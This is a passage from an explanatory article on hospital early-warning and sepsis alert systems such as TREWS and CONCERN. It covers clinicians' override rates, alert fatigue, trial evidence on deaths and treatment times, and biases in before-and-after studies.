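Doctors treated patients 1.75 hours sooner when they confirmed the alert, but the alert didn't speed up treatment for anyone. Doctors confirmed the alerts they already agreed with, and they treated those patients sooner for the same reason.

Henry and colleagues adjusted for age, severity, symptoms, other illnesses and how busy the unit was, which should remove part of this bias. They could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but never wrote down. A doctor who has time to respond to an alert probably also has time to order a drug, and confirming sepsis and prescribing for it may be a single decision. The bias could make the effect on deaths look larger or smaller than it was, since patients with obvious sepsis may be sicker than the rest.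 Henry, one of her senior colleagues and the university also stood to earn revenue from a company that licensed the technology. TREWS may still have helped, and the high response rate and the shorter delays where doctors used it are good reasons to run a randomised trial.

### What a high override rate means

Clinicians responded to an unusually high share of TREWS alerts. Henry and colleagues cite reviews of other systems in which clinicians responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. The commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

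Most research on overrides concerns prescribing alerts, such as warnings that two drugs interact. A 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of interaction alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

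*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, reports results by type of alert. In most of the studies that covered whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or doctors compared the reason for each override with the patient's record and published guidelines.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
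|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |

Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the very wide range for interaction alerts probably arose because the hospitals' alerts and the studies' criteria differed. Allergy alerts are easier to interpret. Doctors often override them because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, and reviewers usually judge these overrides appropriate. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides, and Poly and colleagues list an increase in harm in all five.

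The override rate alone can't show whether staff judged the alerts well. On each of three hypothetical wards, staff could override 80 of 100 alerts and act on the other 20, but the quality of their decisions could still differ between wards.

| | Correct alerts | Correct alerts acted on | Correct alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ward B | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Ward C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

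Staff on ward A have excellent judgement. Staff on ward B do no better than chance, which could happen if they had stopped reading the alerts. Staff on ward C also judge the alerts well, but they have to go through 98 false alarms to find two patients, so they need a better score or none at all. All three wards override 80% of alerts, but a manager who ordered everyone to override less would help only the patients on ward B.

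Faulty software can also make overriding an alert the only sensible response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check the medicines that newly admitted patients take at home, which also appeared by mistake when an outpatient doctor opened the record. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the danger is that clinicians start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the true ones among the false.

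Researchers rarely test for alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue and only three reported inappropriate overrides. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert, since staff with alert fatigue should override all types at similar rates. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so doctors may have underestimated those alerts in particular.

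The TREWS table allows a rough version of this check. About seven in eight dismissals were for patients who didn't meet the sepsis criteria, so most of them look like sound judgement. But clinicians were less likely to answer promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. That could be because of fatigue or because the day was busy.

### Wards with and without the warning

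The best way to avoid the problem with prompt and late responders is to randomize whole wards and count every patient on them, whether or not anyone answered the alerts. Researchers did this with CONCERN, a warning score. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, such as the timing and frequency of their assessments. A nurse who keeps checking on a patient may be worried before the patient's blood pressure changes. The model rates each patient green, yellow or red every hour.

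Like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, CONCERN relies on a clinician's suspicion, but it passes a nurse's worry on to colleagues who may not share it yet.

Sarah Rossetti, Patricia Dykes and their colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in two US health systems, according to Liu's summary for the clinicians' digest JournalFeed. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% on units with the score and 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports that the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower with the score and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter.

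The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists these transfers among the harms that the researchers hoped to reduce. CU Anschutz attributes the rise to staff noticing deterioration and acting sooner, which is plausible given that fewer patients died. But intensive care beds are scarce, and when a unit is full, an extra transfer from one ward can delay a patient on another. That harm would be missing from the trial's results if the delayed patient was on a ward outside the trial, and it would make CONCERN look better if the patient was on a trial ward without the score.

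Still, this is much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison. The reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured label, so other hospitals need to replicate the finding before anyone relies on its size.

Other studies have found smaller benefits or none. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care. Only three measured patient outcomes or treatment after the alert went live. In one, a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when the alert was used, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment does not by itself show that more patients survived.

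*Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found five studies that compared deaths with and without a simpler kind of score, and none showed a significant difference. Only one of the three that measured length of stay reported a significant reduction, from a median of 23 days to 15. The studies may have been too small to detect a modest fall in deaths. Hospitals may also have lacked the staff or intensive care beds to act on accurate warnings.

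### Before and after

More often, a hospital turns an alert on everywhere and compares its results with those of earlier years. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a study of this kind, published in July 2026, of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. After Epic's deterioration index began alerting rapid response teams, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Those percentages correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so some of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients. Other changes in the hospitals' care over the same period could explain more of it.

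*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows how easily a before-and-after result can mislead. It covered a sepsis alert for children in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and staff called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the child.

| | Before | After |
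|---|---|---|
| Visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 | 52 |

The first dose of fluids came 16.7 minutes sooner, which was statistically significant, and antibiotics came ten minutes sooner, which was of borderline significance. The share of children with sepsis who died fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, but that drop and the small changes in intensive care use could be due to chance.

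The fall in mortality is even less certain when deaths are measured against all visits. Staff recorded sepsis in 0.28% of visits before the alert and 0.34% after it. If the alert and the huddles led them to identify milder cases, the share of sepsis patients who died would fall even if no lives were saved. Deaths among children with sepsis fell from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 visits, a drop of 6%, while deaths per sepsis case fell by 23%. Counting milder cases could also make the improvement in treatment speed look larger or smaller than it was. Because the alert and the huddles began together, their effects can't be separated.

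Comparing patients just above and just below an alert's threshold would avoid bias from changes over time, but few such comparisons appear to have been published for hospital alerts.

### The patients with no alert

There is very little direct evidence on whether staff relax when a live score stays low, and none of the studies described here measured it. TREWS failed to flag 1,772 patients with sepsis, but Henry and colleagues studied treatment times only in patients who had an alert. To find omission errors, they would have needed to know how quickly doctors treated patients similar to the unflagged ones before the hospitals installed the system.

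The potential for harm depends on how many patients a score misses. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, the early warning scores in common use often detect fewer than 25% of events such as cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Suppose a score flags 25 of 100 deteriorating patients, and help reaches each of them an hour sooner. If the lack of an alert makes staff just 20 minutes slower to reach the other 75, the losses cancel the gains:

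25 × 60 minutes gained = 75 × 20 minutes lost.

If a score flags 82 of the 100 patients, as TREWS did for sepsis, staff would have to be more than four and a half hours slower with each of the other 18 to cancel the same gain.

A low score could also harm a patient even when it doesn't reassure the nurse at the bedside. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses find it hard to justify their concern about subtle signs when the vital signs are steady or a prediction model has not reached its threshold. Neil's nurse might feel sure that something is wrong but struggle to get a doctor to come because his score is low. Studies of whether low scores make staff less vigilant would miss this delay, because it happens after the nurse has noticed the problem.

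There is just as little evidence on whether alerts take attention away from unflagged patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that nurses used CHARTwatch, a system in Canada that warns when patients may deteriorate, to decide how closely to monitor patients and which nurse to assign to each one. The score therefore also changed the care of patients it did not flag. If the charge nurse gives Maria's nurse fewer patients because Maria's score is high, another nurse has to take more.

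The CONCERN trial is somewhat reassuring because its death rates cover everyone on the units, including patients who stayed green throughout. Any harm from lost attention on those units was therefore smaller than the benefit of the warnings. But death rates don't measure smaller harms, such as late pain relief or a fall on the way to the toilet. Researchers could learn more from the same data by comparing patients who stayed green on units with the display to patients who would have stayed green on units without it.

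### Why clinicians ignore alerts and also trust bad advice

Experiments suggest that clinicians trust wrong advice too readily, while override rates suggest that they ignore most computer alerts. Both can be true because clinicians have to pay attention to an alert before they can judge it. Most experiments test only judgement, since the researchers show each participant the suggestion. An acknowledgement rate of 13% mainly reflects attention. The TREWS records cover both, and they include about 2,200 dismissed alerts for patients who met the sepsis criteria and 5,256 confirmed alerts for patients who did not.

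The frequency of false alarms probably matters most, since ward staff see far more of them than participants in most experiments do. Effort may matter too, because agreeing with an alert on a ward creates work, while agreeing with the suggested diagnosis in an experiment is often the quickest way to finish the case. Henry and colleagues suggest that on busy evening shifts, dismissing a TREWS alert may have seemed quicker than evaluating the patient and filling in the form.

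A third difference is how definite the advice is. An alert of "possible sepsis" prompts a doctor to check the patient, but she might accept "pneumonia, 90%" without checking further. Familiarity also seems to help. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were 22% more likely to answer an alert promptly, as were those in emergency departments, although people who already liked the system may have used it more.

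Some hospitals have changed who gets the alert. Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals use a score that predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Kaiser piloted the score in two hospitals from November 2013 (*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, 2020). When it extended the system to 19 more, it removed the scores from frontline clinicians' dashboards and set up a "Virtual Quality Team" (*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). This spares ward nurses many interruptions, but patients then depend on the team to pass on the right warnings.

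None of these explanations is firmly established for live risk scores. TREWS and version 1 of Epic's model differ in accuracy, display, training data and the support staff received, so comparing their response rates can't show which difference mattered. Clinicians also chose whether to respond to TREWS alerts, so the associations found there may not be causal. A hospital could test the effect of false alarms by randomly assigning wards a high or low alert threshold. Reviewers who don't know the threshold would then count the correct alerts that staff dismissed and the wrong ones they accepted.
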